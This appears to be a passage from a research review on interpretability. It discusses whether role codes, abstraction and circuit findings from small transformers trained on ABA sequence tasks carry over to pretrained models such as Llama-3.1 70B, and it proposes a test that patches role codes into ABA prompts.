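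### From small models to pretrained ones

Accuracy can hide a lack of abstraction in models of any size, because the problem depends on the test and not on the network. It is especially relevant to tests that use countries and their capitals. In ordinary text, "France" and "Japan" are nearly always countries and "Paris" and "Tokyo" nearly always cities, so these words resemble Li and Webb's role-exclusive tokens. A model could identify the roles in "France is to Paris as Japan is to" from the words alone. The ABA task is better in this respect because any fragment can fill either role.

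The importance of diverse data probably carries over to pretrained models as well. They have far more than 500 tokens and encounter a huge variety of patterns, which may help explain why they develop role codes. The thresholds do not carry over, because the flip rate at 50 tokens ranged from 0% to 96% depending on model size and changed with further training. Words in natural text also differ greatly in frequency and in how many roles they can fill. The results of Anand and colleagues suggest that one model might use memory for common words and context for rare ones.

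Circuits found in small models are a poor guide to the details of circuits in large ones. Li and Webb's transformers solved nearly the same problem as Llama-3.1 70B but applied the rule differently, and the algebra models developed strategies suited to groups. Training a small model can show that a mechanism is possible and which training data makes it more likely to develop, but researchers still have to look for that mechanism in the pretrained model.

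The fading of structural learning has the most direct support, since Anand and colleagues observed it in Pythia-1.4B and found a similar failure in GPT-2 Large. Both models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for Llama-3.1 70B or newer models. Researchers could test this with the ABA prompts suggested earlier, which use novel tokens only in the complete lines. If a large model failed, they could take a role code from ordinary prompts and add it at the third item of each complete line. If the model then chose the right token from the last line, that would mean its later heads can still apply the rule, and that it had failed to detect that two unfamiliar items were the same.
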